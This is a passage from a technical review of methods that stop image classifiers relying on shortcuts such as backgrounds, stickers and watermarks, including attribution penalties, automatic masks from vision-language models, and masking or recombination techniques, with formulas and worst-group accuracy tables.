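Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). The user marks a region in the training pictures and sets a target for its contribution, which is zero if the region is irrelevant. Contextual decomposition calculates the actual contribution, and training minimises

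$$L = -\sum_i\sum_c y_{ic}\log\hat{y}_{ic} + \lambda\sum_i\sum_S \left\|u_{i,S} - t_{i,S}\right\|_1$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $u_{i,S}$ is the contribution of region $S$ in image $i$ after a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and $t_{i,S}$ is the target for that contribution. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. Because the contribution is computed in a forward pass, training needs no second derivatives. It uses only slightly more memory than standard training, while the simplest gradient penalties more than double the memory used.

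The penalty can also target features that aren't tied to a location in the image. When digits could be classified by their colour, Rieger and colleagues set the contribution of every individual pixel to zero, so the network could use only combinations of pixels. This pushed it towards using shape instead of colour, which a mask could not have separated from the digit.

Their main image test used 21,654 skin-lesion pictures from ISIC, where the coloured stickers appear only beside benign lesions. To find the stickers automatically, they divided each picture into segments of similar colour and marked those that differed strongly from typical light skin. This rule would probably need changing for darker skin. They trained the last layers of a pretrained VGG16, an older convolutional network. In the table, AUC is the area under the curve, and F1 combines the share of malignant lesions found with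 the share of malignant predictions that are correct.

| Training | AUC, no stickers | F1, no stickers | AUC, all test pictures | F1, all test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Standard, without the sticker pictures | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but only slightly better than leaving the sticker pictures out of training. The comparison with the gradient penalty is weak, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and prevented a wide search for good settings. The data also contain no malignant lesion with a sticker, so the test could not measure the most dangerous error, calling a cancer benign because a sticker is present. When *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) repeated the comparison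 on skin pictures, CDEP did not improve accuracy on those without stickers (87.9%, against 88.4% for standard training).

A contribution of zero also doesn't guarantee that a region has no effect. In the earlier example of a ReLU that receives 3 from the bird and −2 from the water, the water's contribution is 0 when the user marks it, so there is nothing to penalise, even though removing the water would raise the output from 1 to 3.

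### Penalising background relevance for every class

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2022), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, penalise maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They call the resulting classifier an ISNet, for "implicit segmentation neural network". Training requires an object mask for each picture, but the trained network needs only the picture and runs as fast as it would after standard training.

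For each picture, the method produces one LRP map per class. It takes absolute values, divides them by the average on the object and pools the background values into a single number $r_k$. With the usual settings, the background loss for $K$ classes comes to

$$L_{\text{bg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln(1+r_k), \qquad r_k = \underset{\text{background}}{\text{pool}}\left(\frac{|H_k|}{\text{mean}_{\text{object}}\,|H_k|}\right)$$

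where $H_k$ is the map for class $k$. Because of the division, the network cannot lower the loss by shrinking all relevance equally, which is a weakness of the plain gradient penalty. A second term keeps the total relevance on the object within a fixed range.

The pooling lies between an average and a maximum. Suppose the only part of the background with any relevance is a mark that covers 1% of it and has ten times the object's average relevance. Average pooling would give a loss of 0.10, and maximum pooling would give 2.40. Pooling closer to the maximum therefore penalises small marks more strongly, though it can make training less stable.

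Every class needs a relevance map because a network can use the background to lower the scores of other classes. If "waterbird" and "landbird" both score 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Water can raise the probability of "waterbird" to 0.88 by adding 2 to the "waterbird" score or by subtracting 2 from the "landbird" score. In the second case, the map for "waterbird" shows no relevance on the water.

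To test this, Bassi and colleagues added a triangle, square or circle to the background according to the label. They then evaluated the networks with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with shapes that matched the wrong class. The table shows the F1 score averaged over classes for a small set of photographs of three dog breeds and for chest X-rays (healthy, pneumonia or COVID-19).

| Method | Dogs: same | Dogs: none | Dogs: wrong | X-rays: same | X-rays: none | X-rays: wrong |
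|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Gradient-times-input penalty | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Erase background, then classify | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ISNet | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

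Only ISNet and the two-step system that erases the background were unaffected by the shapes on both datasets, and a third test on faces gave the same result. The Grad-CAM penalty hardly helped on the dog images. Bassi and colleagues argue that a network can learn to produce a Grad-CAM map with a clean background while the background still influences its output.

The gradient-times-input penalty matched ISNet on the dog images with a 19-layer network, but not on the X-rays with a 121-layer network. Since LRP-ε is closely related to gradient times input, the difference must come from details such as ISNet's $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and its special rule for the first layer, which Bassi and colleagues say make the maps less noisy.

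They also trained on X-rays without added shapes. In these datasets, the classes came from different hospitals, so the background could reveal the source. On COVID-19 X-rays from other hospitals, the average F1 was 0.77 for ISNet, 0.65 for the two-step system and 0.55 for both standard training and the gradient penalty. For tuberculosis, standard training scored more than 0.98 on X-rays from the original sources and 0.57 on those from outside, while ISNet scored 0.97 and 0.74.

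ISNet made these large gains on real shortcuts using lung masks that another network produced. But ignoring the background cannot by itself explain why ISNet did so much better than the two-step system, which also removes everything outside the lungs. Bassi and colleagues suggest that erasing the background makes the outline of the lungs a new cue.

LRP can still miss a region whose effect has levelled off. In the earlier example of $\min(1, x_2)$, the ReLU outputs zero at $x_2 = 2$ and passes no relevance back to the patch, so the LRP penalty misses the patch, as the gradient penalty does.

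Producing a map for every class is also slow when there are many classes. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) made training time independent of the number of classes. With 120 classes, training was about 50 times faster.

### Fine-tuning a vision transformer's relevance map

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, correct a finished network instead of training a new one. Their relevance map $R$ combines a transformer's gradients with its attention values, which determine how much each token draws on the others. With $S$ equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and MSE the mean squared difference, the two relevance losses are

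$$L_{\text{bg}} = \text{MSE}\big(R \odot (1-S),\, 0\big), \qquad L_{\text{fg}} = \text{MSE}\big(R \odot S,\, 1\big)$$

The first lowers relevance on the background, and the second spreads it over more of the object, because the original networks sometimes relied on only a few patches. A third loss, $L_{\text{cls}}$, raises the probability of the class that the network already predicts. Without it, the maps come to resemble the masks while accuracy collapses. The total is

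$$L = 0.8\,(2L_{\text{bg}} + 0.3L_{\text{fg}}) + 0.2L_{\text{cls}}$$

The foreground weight is small because a good classifier may have reason to concentrate on one part of the object.

Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned several transformers on 1,500 ImageNet pictures, three from each of 500 classes. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, and by 5.0 points on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and viewpoints. Gains were smaller on artistic renditions (2.7 points) and sketches (0.9 points). We would expect this if the method works by reducing reliance on backgrounds, since such pictures often have little or no background.

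Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell slightly. When *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* repeated the method on three transformers, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Masks from TokenCut, which finds objects without human labels, worked about as well as hand-drawn masks and often better. None of these test sets has labels for which shortcut is present in a picture, so the results are averages and give little information about the worst group.

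### Which loss, layer and attribution method?

Rao, Böhle and colleagues compared four losses in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, using two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO. They used bounding boxes, which take less work to draw than outlines but include some background. In the formulas, $M$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, $A^+$ is the positive part of the attribution map, and a hat means the map has been divided by its largest value. $P$ is the number of positions in the map.

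| Loss | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $-\sum M A^+ / \sum A^+$ | Moves attribution into the box |
| L1 | $\frac{1}{P}\sum \lvert M - \hat{A}^+ \rvert$ | Fills the box evenly and empties the rest |
| Cross-entropy | $-\sum M \log \hat{A}^+ / \sum M$ | Raises attribution in the box but ignores the rest |
| Generalised gradient penalty | $\sum (1-M)\hat{A}^2$ | Lowers attribution outside the box |

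The energy loss gave the best trade-off between F1 and attribution mass, the share of positive attribution inside the box. It also concentrated attribution on the object within the box, because it doesn't reward filling the corners. The L1 loss did best on overlap between the attribution map and the box.

Penalties on the last layer worked for every type of network. For detailed maps at the input, B-cos networks did best, with an attribution mass of 71.7% at an F1 of 79.4%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 55.8%, at an F1 of 69.0%. Optimising maps at the input takes a lot of computation, but penalising a middle layer of a B-cos network improved these maps about as much and made training 1.7 times as fast.

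A small number of annotations was enough to change the maps. With boxes on 25 images, 1% of the VOC training set, attribution mass rose by up to 23 points and F1 fell by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the images gave results similar to boxes on all of them. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% hardly affected results with the energy loss but clearly worsened those with the L1 loss, which encourages attribution to fill the extra space.

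These figures mostly describe the maps that the training was designed to improve. A test on Waterbirds, with bird type and background perfectly correlated in the training pictures, is more informative about reliance. With boxes on 1% of the training pictures (roughly 50 boxes), worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the energy loss and to 51.1% with L1. The network still misclassified almost half of the waterbirds on land, possibly because Rao and colleagues penalise the map of only one correct class per picture. This leaves the network free to use the background as evidence against the other class.

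### Masks from a sentence

Vision-language models can replace hand-drawn masks with one short description that covers the whole dataset. An early example is GALS, from *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022). For Waterbirds, GALS prompts CLIP with "a photo of a bird" and "an image of a bird" and uses CLIP's Grad-CAM map to guide an attribution penalty.

Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, a thesis at Brown University, changes both the masks and the penalty. The method, R4RR (for "right for the right regions", and unrelated to R4), uses WeCLIP+, which refines CLIP's maps with features from DINO. Prompts name the object and common backgrounds. The classifier's own map is a class activation map, which weights the last layer's feature maps by their importance for the class, much like Grad-CAM. Training then adds the Kullback–Leibler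 divergence between the two maps:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_j T_j \log\frac{T_j}{Q_j}, \qquad Q_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

$T_j$ is the share of the WeCLIP+ map in cell $j$, and $a_j$ is the classifier's map rescaled to between 0 and 1. Because of this rescaling, no cell can have more than $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of another. If a bird fills 10 of 49 cells, even a perfect map leaves 59% of $Q$ on the background. The loss therefore never reaches zero, but it is lowest when $a_j$ is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere.

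The thesis gives these worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs. AFR retrains only the last layer and gives more weight to pictures the network predicts poorly. RedMeat is a set of photographs of five kinds of meat, and its "worst group" is the class with the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard training | GALS | AFR | R4RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% link | 71.2% | 76.0% | 90.4% | 87.1% |
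| Waterbirds, 100% link | 40.3% | 57.2% | 38.4% | 84.8% |
| Decoy MNIST | 0.0% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% |
| RedMeat | 48.0% | 57.0% | 58.2% | 60.9% |

R4RR's advantage is clearest when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. AFR did better when 95% of the training pictures followed the shortcut, because it could learn from the exceptions. R4RR's lead on RedMeat is within the variation between runs. Yang tuned all the methods on Waterbirds validation pictures that show each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so the results depend on having some data in which the shortcut fails.

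Better masks explain only part of R4RR's improvement over GALS. On Waterbirds with a 100% link, the GALS penalty with WeCLIP+ maps reached 40.9%, while the R4RR penalty with CLIP maps from GALS reached 76.2%. The order of training also mattered. R4RR trains on the labels first and then adds the alignment loss. Using both losses from the start gave 63.4%, and starting with alignment alone gave 44.6%.

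The thesis also measured how often the most highlighted point lay on the bird. On Waterbirds with a 100% link between bird type and background, GALS and a method that only balances the class sizes both scored 59.3%, but worst-group accuracy was 57.2% for GALS and 32.9% for the other method. This measure is therefore a poor substitute for testing accuracy when the background changes.

### Masks for parts of an object

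*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (March 2026) builds on the method of Chefer and colleagues but replaces object masks with masks for named features, such as "wings" and "long beak". A language model proposes the features, and GroundedSAM, which segments image regions that match a text prompt, is used to find them in sample pictures. The method drops features found in too few pictures, leaving 1,852 for 500 classes. Fine-tuning then raises relevance on these features and lowers it elsewhere.

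On ImageNet-A, the accuracy of ViT-B, a standard transformer, rose from 16.1% to 26.1% with feature masks and to 24.1% with object masks and the same loss. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, accuracy rose by 1.0 point with feature masks and fell by 1.3 points with object masks. But the paper's tables give figures from 24.1% to 27.8% for the fine-tuned ViT-B on ImageNet-A. The advantage of naming parts is uncertain because this range is wider than the gap between the two kinds of mask.

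It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from suppressing the background. Without the loss on regions outside the mask, ImageNet-A accuracy fell from 24.1% to 19.1%, but ObjectNet accuracy fell only from 42.3% to 41.7%, still above the original 35.1%. Raising relevance on the object may itself reduce relevance on the background, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### Asking a vision-language model to judge the evidence

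Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, start from what the classifier already uses. Their method, LVLM-VA, works as follows:

1. It selects the training pictures on which the classifier is most certain, since a shortcut often makes a network confident.
2. It produces an attribution map for each and groups nearby areas of positive attribution into clusters.
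3. GPT-4o receives the picture, the clusters and an expert's short description of the class, and explains which clusters are relevant. A second call turns the explanation into a yes or no for each cluster.
4. The rejected clusters become the mask for a gradient penalty, and the classifier trains further.

One test of LVLM-VA used 1,000 knee X-rays in which hospital tags appeared on 50% of healthy knees and 2.5% of arthritic ones. In the test set, tags were equally common in both classes. LVLM-VA raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points without lowering average accuracy. Discarding training images until the groups were equal in size raised worst-group accuracy further but lowered average accuracy considerably. Two other established methods, Deep Feature Reweighting and Just Train Twice, gave no consistent gain. On images of skin lesions with coloured bandages, LVLM-VA again improved worst-group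 accuracy without reducing average accuracy.

### When an automatic mask is wrong

Occasional mistakes in the maps seem to do little harm. Yang inverted 15% of the WeCLIP+ maps, so that they highlighted the background, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a 100% link fell only from 84.8% to 84.0%. Blurring 15% of the maps had no clear effect. On RedMeat, where the maps are probably less reliable, the two changes lowered accuracy by 1.5 and 2.2 points, less than the variation between runs.

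More frequent mistakes reduce the benefit. In LVLM-VA, Koebler and colleagues measured how often a rejected cluster contained part of a hospital tag. The rate was 42% for GPT-4o-mini, 87% for GPT-4o and 100% for GPT-5, and worst-group accuracy rose by 9, 16 and 20 points respectively. The gains varied by up to 9 points between runs, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact differences between them.

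The shape of the regions matters as well as the accuracy of the verdicts. When Koebler and colleagues replaced their clusters with segments from the Segment Anything Model, the verdicts were just as accurate, but the gain fell from 16 to 11 points. The segments often contained parts of the knee along with the tag, so the penalty also discouraged the classifier from using the knee.

Systematic mistakes are a greater concern, because the other masks cannot correct them. In GALS, the classifier had more trouble locating the object when CLIP's map missed it, and Yang warns that R4RR may likewise learn a consistent error in its maps. A mask can also be accurate and still include the shortcut. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* allows useful context, such as water for recognising a duck. On Waterbirds, a mask that included the water would encourage the network to use the shortcut.

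## Masking and recombining regions that a model selects

Attribution penalties need a mask for each image, or at least a description from which another model can make one. Several methods avoid this annotation by choosing which regions to hide or reuse with a second network or with a rough map of the evidence a trained classifier uses. But a region with high attribution may be either the object or the shortcut, so each method needs another way to tell them apart.

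### Hiding the strongest evidence

One approach is to hide whatever a network relies on most and then train it further, so that it has to find other evidence. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, begin with a network after standard training. They compute a map for each training picture with XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, and black out the pixels with the highest values:

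$$\hat{x} = x \odot \mathbf{1}\left[A \le \mu + 2\sigma\right]$$

Here $A$ is the map enlarged to the size of the picture, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its values. The network then trains for one pass through the masked pictures at a low learning rate. With more passes or a higher rate, it lost what it had learned before.

In one test, the network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A blue square appeared in the corner of 99% of the training pictures of the lower digits and 1% of those of the higher digits. On test pictures with this pattern reversed, MaskTune scored 98.3%, while masking random areas scored 59.1%. With two coloured patches instead of one square, one round of masking scored 24.7%, but a second round that added new masks to the old ones scored 97.0%. The number of shortcuts is usually unknown, so Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues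 suggest stopping when the network can no longer fit the masked training pictures.

MaskTune hides the image region a model relies on most, whether or not that region is a shortcut. If a network recognises cows by their heads, hiding the heads should make it learn the texture of the skin as well. On ImageNet, where the hidden region is often part of the object, accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 78.2%.

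The mask may hide too much of the object. Suppose a network recognises a duck on a lake mainly by the duck. If the mask covers most of the duck, what remains is a lake labelled "waterbird", and further training on that image strengthens the network's reliance on the lake. If the mask covers only the head, the network can still learn the label from the rest of the duck.

### Decompose-and-Compose

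In *Decompose-and-Compose*, Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) criticise MaskTune for assuming that the most attributed region is the shortcut. They measured attribution after standard training on two datasets and got opposite results. On Waterbirds, the bird's pixels had higher average attribution than the background. Each Dominoes picture combines a photograph of a car or truck with a handwritten 0 or 1 that matches the label 90% of the time. On this dataset, the digit had higher average attribution than the vehicle. Both differences were largest on low-loss pictures.

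The average attribution per pixel can be higher on the bird even when the network also uses the background. A bird that covers 20% of the picture and has twice the background's attribution per pixel receives only a third of the total. The network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 70.8%, so the background affected its predictions.

Decompose-and-Compose uses the map to split each picture into two parts, then combines parts from different pictures:

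1. Train a network normally and compute an XGrad-CAM map for each training picture.
2. Mask the 20% of pixels with the lowest attribution, then 40%, 60% and 80%, and record the loss each time.
3. Find the elbow, the point at which the loss begins to rise sharply, and split the picture there.
4. In each training batch, select the pictures with the lowest loss and pair each with one that has a different label.
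5. Paste the object part of one picture onto the remainder of the other, and keep the label of the picture that supplied the object.
6. Retrain the network's last layer on the original and combined pictures.

Suppose the loss on a picture is 0.05 with nothing masked, then 0.05, 0.06, 0.10 and 1.50 as the masked share rises. The algorithm draws a straight line between the first and last points and finds the elbow, which is the point furthest below the line. In this example the elbow is at 60% masked, so the method keeps the 40% of pixels with the highest attribution as one part and treats the rest as the other. With only these five points, the elbow can fall at 20%, 40% or 60%, so the high-attribution part always covers at least 40% of the picture. If the bird is smaller than that, this part also includes some of the original background.

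Let $m_i$ equal 1 on the part of picture $x_i$ that the method treats as the object and 0 elsewhere. The combination of $x_i$ with a picture $x_j$ is

$$\hat{x} = m_i \odot x_i + (1-m_i)\odot(1-m_j)\odot x_j + (1-m_i)\odot m_j \odot b$$

The first term keeps the object from $x_i$, and the second adds the background from $x_j$ wherever that object does not cover it. The third fills any hole left by the object removed from $x_j$ with $b$, the average colour of the batch. If $x_i$ shows a duck on a lake and $x_j$ shows a thrush in a forest, the result is a duck in a forest, possibly with a plain patch where the thrush was.

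Most images with a low loss follow the shortcut, so swapping their backgrounds produces the combinations that are rare in the training set, without requiring background labels. The split between foreground and background is also more reliable for these images, because the network relies on irrelevant regions more often when an image is difficult, and the combined image may then get the wrong label.

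The loss for retraining adds the average loss on the combined pictures, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, to the average loss on the original ones:

$$L = L_{\text{original}} + \alpha L_{\text{combined}}$$

### Deciding which part is the shortcut

The split does not show which part is the object, so Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues retrain the last layer twice, assuming a different part is the object each time. They keep the version with the higher worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Each picture in that set needs a group label that identifies both its class and its shortcut.

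The table shows the validation results. MetaShift contains cats and dogs photographed with objects such as sofas and bikes. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and the task is to distinguish blond hair from other hair colors. Few of the men are blond, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut.

| Dataset | High-attribution part treated as the object | Low-attribution part treated as the object |
|---|---|---|
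| Waterbirds | 88.4% | 22.6% |
| MetaShift | 79.0% | 45.0% |
| Dominoes | 19.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 84.6% | 83.9% |

Choosing the wrong region does a lot of damage. If the method treats the lake in the duck image as the object, it keeps the lake and cuts out the duck. The hole then contains whichever part of the thrush falls there, and plain colour elsewhere. The label is still "waterbird", so the network learns to give that label to a lake with no waterbird in it.

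On three of the datasets, the two versions differ by at least 34 points. A few group-labelled pictures from the rarest group would probably be enough to choose between them, and a person could perhaps decide by looking at a handful of masks. However, the same validation set was also used to choose $\alpha$ and the share of low-loss pictures to combine from 60 possible pairs of values.

On CelebA, the choice makes little difference. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues think the high-attribution part misses some of the hair, so both parts contain evidence about its colour. The hair also contains shortcuts. In the dataset, about 0.6% of blond people are bald or wear a hat, compared with 8% of the others, and exchanging regions cannot remove a link between two properties of the same hair.

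### Results for both methods

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues report the following worst-group accuracies on test images. Deep Feature Reweighting is a useful comparison because it retrains the last layer on group-labelled validation images, whereas Decompose-and-Compose uses those images only to choose its settings.

| Dataset | Standard training | MaskTune | Decompose-and-Compose | Deep Feature Reweighting |
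|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 86.4% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| MetaShift | 61.3% | 66.3% | 78.3% | 72.8% |
| Dominoes | 72.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| CelebA | 41.7% | 79.4% | 81.9% | 88.3% |

Decompose-and-Compose has a clear advantage over Deep Feature Reweighting only on MetaShift, where the test backgrounds do not appear in the training set. If group-labelled images are already available, training on them is simpler, and on Waterbirds it took 4 minutes instead of 19.

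MaskTune's result on Waterbirds is not comparable with the others in that row. It is identical to the figure that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues obtained on a corrected version of the dataset. They had removed pictures whose backgrounds already contained birds and corrected the labels of some species. On this version, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, so MaskTune improved it by 5.6 points, not 15.6. Average accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.0%. In their own tests on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 78.0%.

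The results across datasets do not fit the criticism of MaskTune very well. MaskTune did worse than standard training on Dominoes, where the most attributed part was the shortcut, but it helped on Waterbirds, where the most attributed part was the bird. It may have done worse on Dominoes because the mask covered only some of the digit and the remaining strokes still distinguished a 0 from a 1. The improvement on Waterbirds fits Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' explanation that the network learns to use more of the picture.

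Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also tested MaskTune on nine broad ImageNet classes with edited backgrounds. Accuracy rose modestly, from 75.6% to 78.6% when objects appeared on random backgrounds and from 85.6% to 88.1% when the background was missing, but fell from 96.3% to 95.6% on the original pictures. They say MaskTune may fail when the shortcut is a slight change to every pixel, such as the colour cast of a particular camera.

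### A second network that erases small shortcuts

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, rely on the size of the shortcut instead of an attribution map. They place an image-editing network, which they call a lens, in front of the classifier. One part of the lens produces a map $A$ of where to edit, with values between 0 and 1, and the other produces replacement pixels $R$. The edited picture is

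$$I' = A \odot R + (1-A)\odot I$$

The classifier and the lens train together, the classifier to reduce the classification loss and the lens to increase it. If the classifier relies on a coloured dot, changing the dot is an effective way to increase the loss, and the classifier then has to learn from pictures in which the dot no longer helps.

Without limits, the lens could erase the object as well. Müller and colleagues therefore keep the part that produces $A$ small, so that it can find only simple patterns, and penalise edits beyond a fixed share $\rho$ of the picture:

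$$L_{\text{edit}} = \max(\rho, \bar{A}) - \rho$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average of $A$. With $\rho$ at 2.5%, an average of 4% incurs a penalty of 1.5 percentage points. The classifier also trains on the unedited pictures. Otherwise it stopped using the shortcut, the lens stopped erasing it, and the cycle began again.

They tested the lens on CIFAR-10 and on greyscale ImageNet pictures of geese and pelicans. The table gives accuracy on pictures without the shortcut.

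| Training pictures | Shortcut | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour of a dot | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Position of a dot | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Geese and pelicans | None | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Geese and pelicans | Logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans | Watermark across the picture | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens recoloured the dots when their colour revealed the class and painted over them when their position did. It was much less effective against the watermark, which covers the whole picture. This is to be expected, since the method is based on the assumption that shortcuts are small, and Müller and colleagues leave backgrounds to future work. The same assumption could be harmful when the object is small, because erasing a hockey puck or a ping-pong ball might then be the smallest edit.

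The edit limit also requires some knowledge of the shortcut. For the dot's position, the best $\rho$ was about the share of the picture the dot covered, and Müller and colleagues found it by testing on clean pictures. They had no clean pictures for a set of chest X-rays, so they compared Grad-CAM maps. With the lens, the highlighted areas moved from text in the corners towards the lungs. This is encouraging, but Grad-CAM maps can look better without the network correspondingly changing what it relies on.

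### New pictures from the evidence for a mistake

A classifier's errors also help identify its shortcuts. If a network labels a dog on a bed as a cat, the bed may well be the region that supported "cat". In *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) use such errors to create more pictures of dogs on beds, a method they call "spurious correlations guided synthesis" (SCGS).

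SCGS collects the training pictures that a normally trained network gets wrong. Within each class, it groups these pictures by the network's internal features, since different groups may involve different shortcuts, and takes a sample from each group. Grad-CAM++, another variant of Grad-CAM, then highlights the region that supports the wrong label. The image generator Stable Diffusion keeps that region and repaints the rest of the picture, with the true label as its prompt. Li and colleagues add the repainted pictures to the training set and continue training.

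| Dataset | Standard training | New pictures, no mask | SCGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 62.2% | 68.8% | 75.3% |
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 73.5% | 77.9% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 64.5% | 69.6% |

These are worst-group accuracies. In the middle column, Stable Diffusion produced variations of the misclassified pictures without a mask. These variations alone account for about half of the improvement on MetaShift and Waterbirds and almost four fifths on CelebA. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having more pictures like the misclassified ones, and the attribution map adds a smaller but consistent gain.

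Li and colleagues write that SCGS has little effect on large datasets and report a 9.7% gain on CelebA. But their table shows a 24-point gain on that dataset, the largest of the three gains, although average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.5%.

SCGS doesn't require human masks, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that the evidence for a wrong label is a shortcut, though a network may also confuse two birds because they look alike. The second is that the generator can paint a convincing example of the true class around the preserved region. SCGS also works only on pictures that the network misclassifies. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds classified every training picture correctly, so SCGS would have had no pictures to repaint.

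### Small regions that change the decision

In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) present subset-selected counterfactual augmentation (SS-CA), which looks for regions whose removal would change the prediction to another class. Like MaskTune, it is meant to make a network use more of the available evidence. For example, the network should still recognise a swan by its neck or wings when its head is hidden.

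The method divides the picture into regions and picks a rival class at random from those with the next-highest scores. It then adds one region at a time to a set $S$, always choosing the region that most increases

$$F(S) = \lambda_1 f_r(x_{-S}) + \lambda_2\big(1 - f_y(x_{-S})\big) + \lambda_1\big(1 - f_r(x_S)\big) + \lambda_2 f_y(x_S)$$

Here $f_y$ and $f_r$ are the probabilities of the correct class and the rival class, $x_{-S}$ is the image without the chosen regions, and $x_S$ contains only those regions. The first two terms favour regions whose removal helps the rival class, and the last two favour regions that support the correct label on their own.

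SS-CA then weakens the chosen regions instead of deleting them, by filling them with a mixture of a low-detail version of the image, a blurred version and the average colour. It uses the edited image for training only if the edit reduces the correct class's lead without changing the predicted label.

The accuracy of a CLIP image encoder with a trainable final layer rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and from 31.6% to 49.7% on artistic renditions. The accuracy of a ResNet-101 barely changed on ordinary pictures (79.0% to 78.9%) and rose from 36.8% to 38.4% on renditions.

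Most of CLIP's improvement came from the way SS-CA fills the regions. With region selection and a simpler edit, CLIP reached 72.4% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 34.8% on renditions, and the mixed fill accounted for the rest of the gain. The comparison does not include the mixed fill on random regions, so it is unclear how much the search for regions contributes. The attribution method can also matter. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using regions chosen by a counterfactual version of Grad-CAM lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 89.1%.

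These tests measure average accuracy, so they provide little information about shortcuts. The last two terms of $F(S)$ favour strong evidence for the correct label, wherever it is in the image. If that evidence is the swan's neck, the network may learn to use the wings or, just as easily, the water.

### Masks inside the network

*AIM* makes masking part of the classifier itself. A convolutional network processes a picture in stages, each with a coarser grid than the last. AIM adds a small network to several of these stages that decides which grid positions to keep. If $T_\ell(x)$ is the processed feature map at stage $\ell$ and $B_\ell$ a mask of zeros and ones, the masked features are

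$$O_\ell = T_\ell(x) \odot B_\ell$$

The method enlarges the coarser masked maps, adds them to the finer ones and classifies the picture from the sum. The yes-or-no decision to keep a position has no useful gradient, so training uses the Gumbel-softmax, which provides an approximate one. The mask networks can learn from the classification loss alone. An optional second loss gradually lowers the share of positions they keep from 100% to a target such as 25% or 35%.

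AIM is based on the conjecture that a network limited to some of its features will select those that generalise best. The table shows worst-group accuracy for two versions of Waterbirds and average accuracy for TravelingBirds, in which each of 200 species has its own type of background in training but not in testing. The ranges cover different AIM settings.

| Network | Waterbirds, 95% link | Waterbirds, 100% link | TravelingBirds |
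|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 81.6% | 39.6% | 59.5% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny with AIM | 90.7–92.7% | 73.6–78.1% | 71.0–77.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.1% | 41.3% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50 with AIM | 76.0–77.3% | 40.1–52.2% | 64.0–65.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.6% | 36.5% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-101 with AIM | 82.4% | 38.1–38.8% | 44.0–45.1% |

The gains for ConvNeXt-tiny are large, and AIM increases the computation for a prediction by only 2% to 24%, depending on the network and setting. But when bird and background were perfectly correlated, the ResNets improved little or not at all, except in one ResNet-50 setting where the results had a standard deviation of 9 points.

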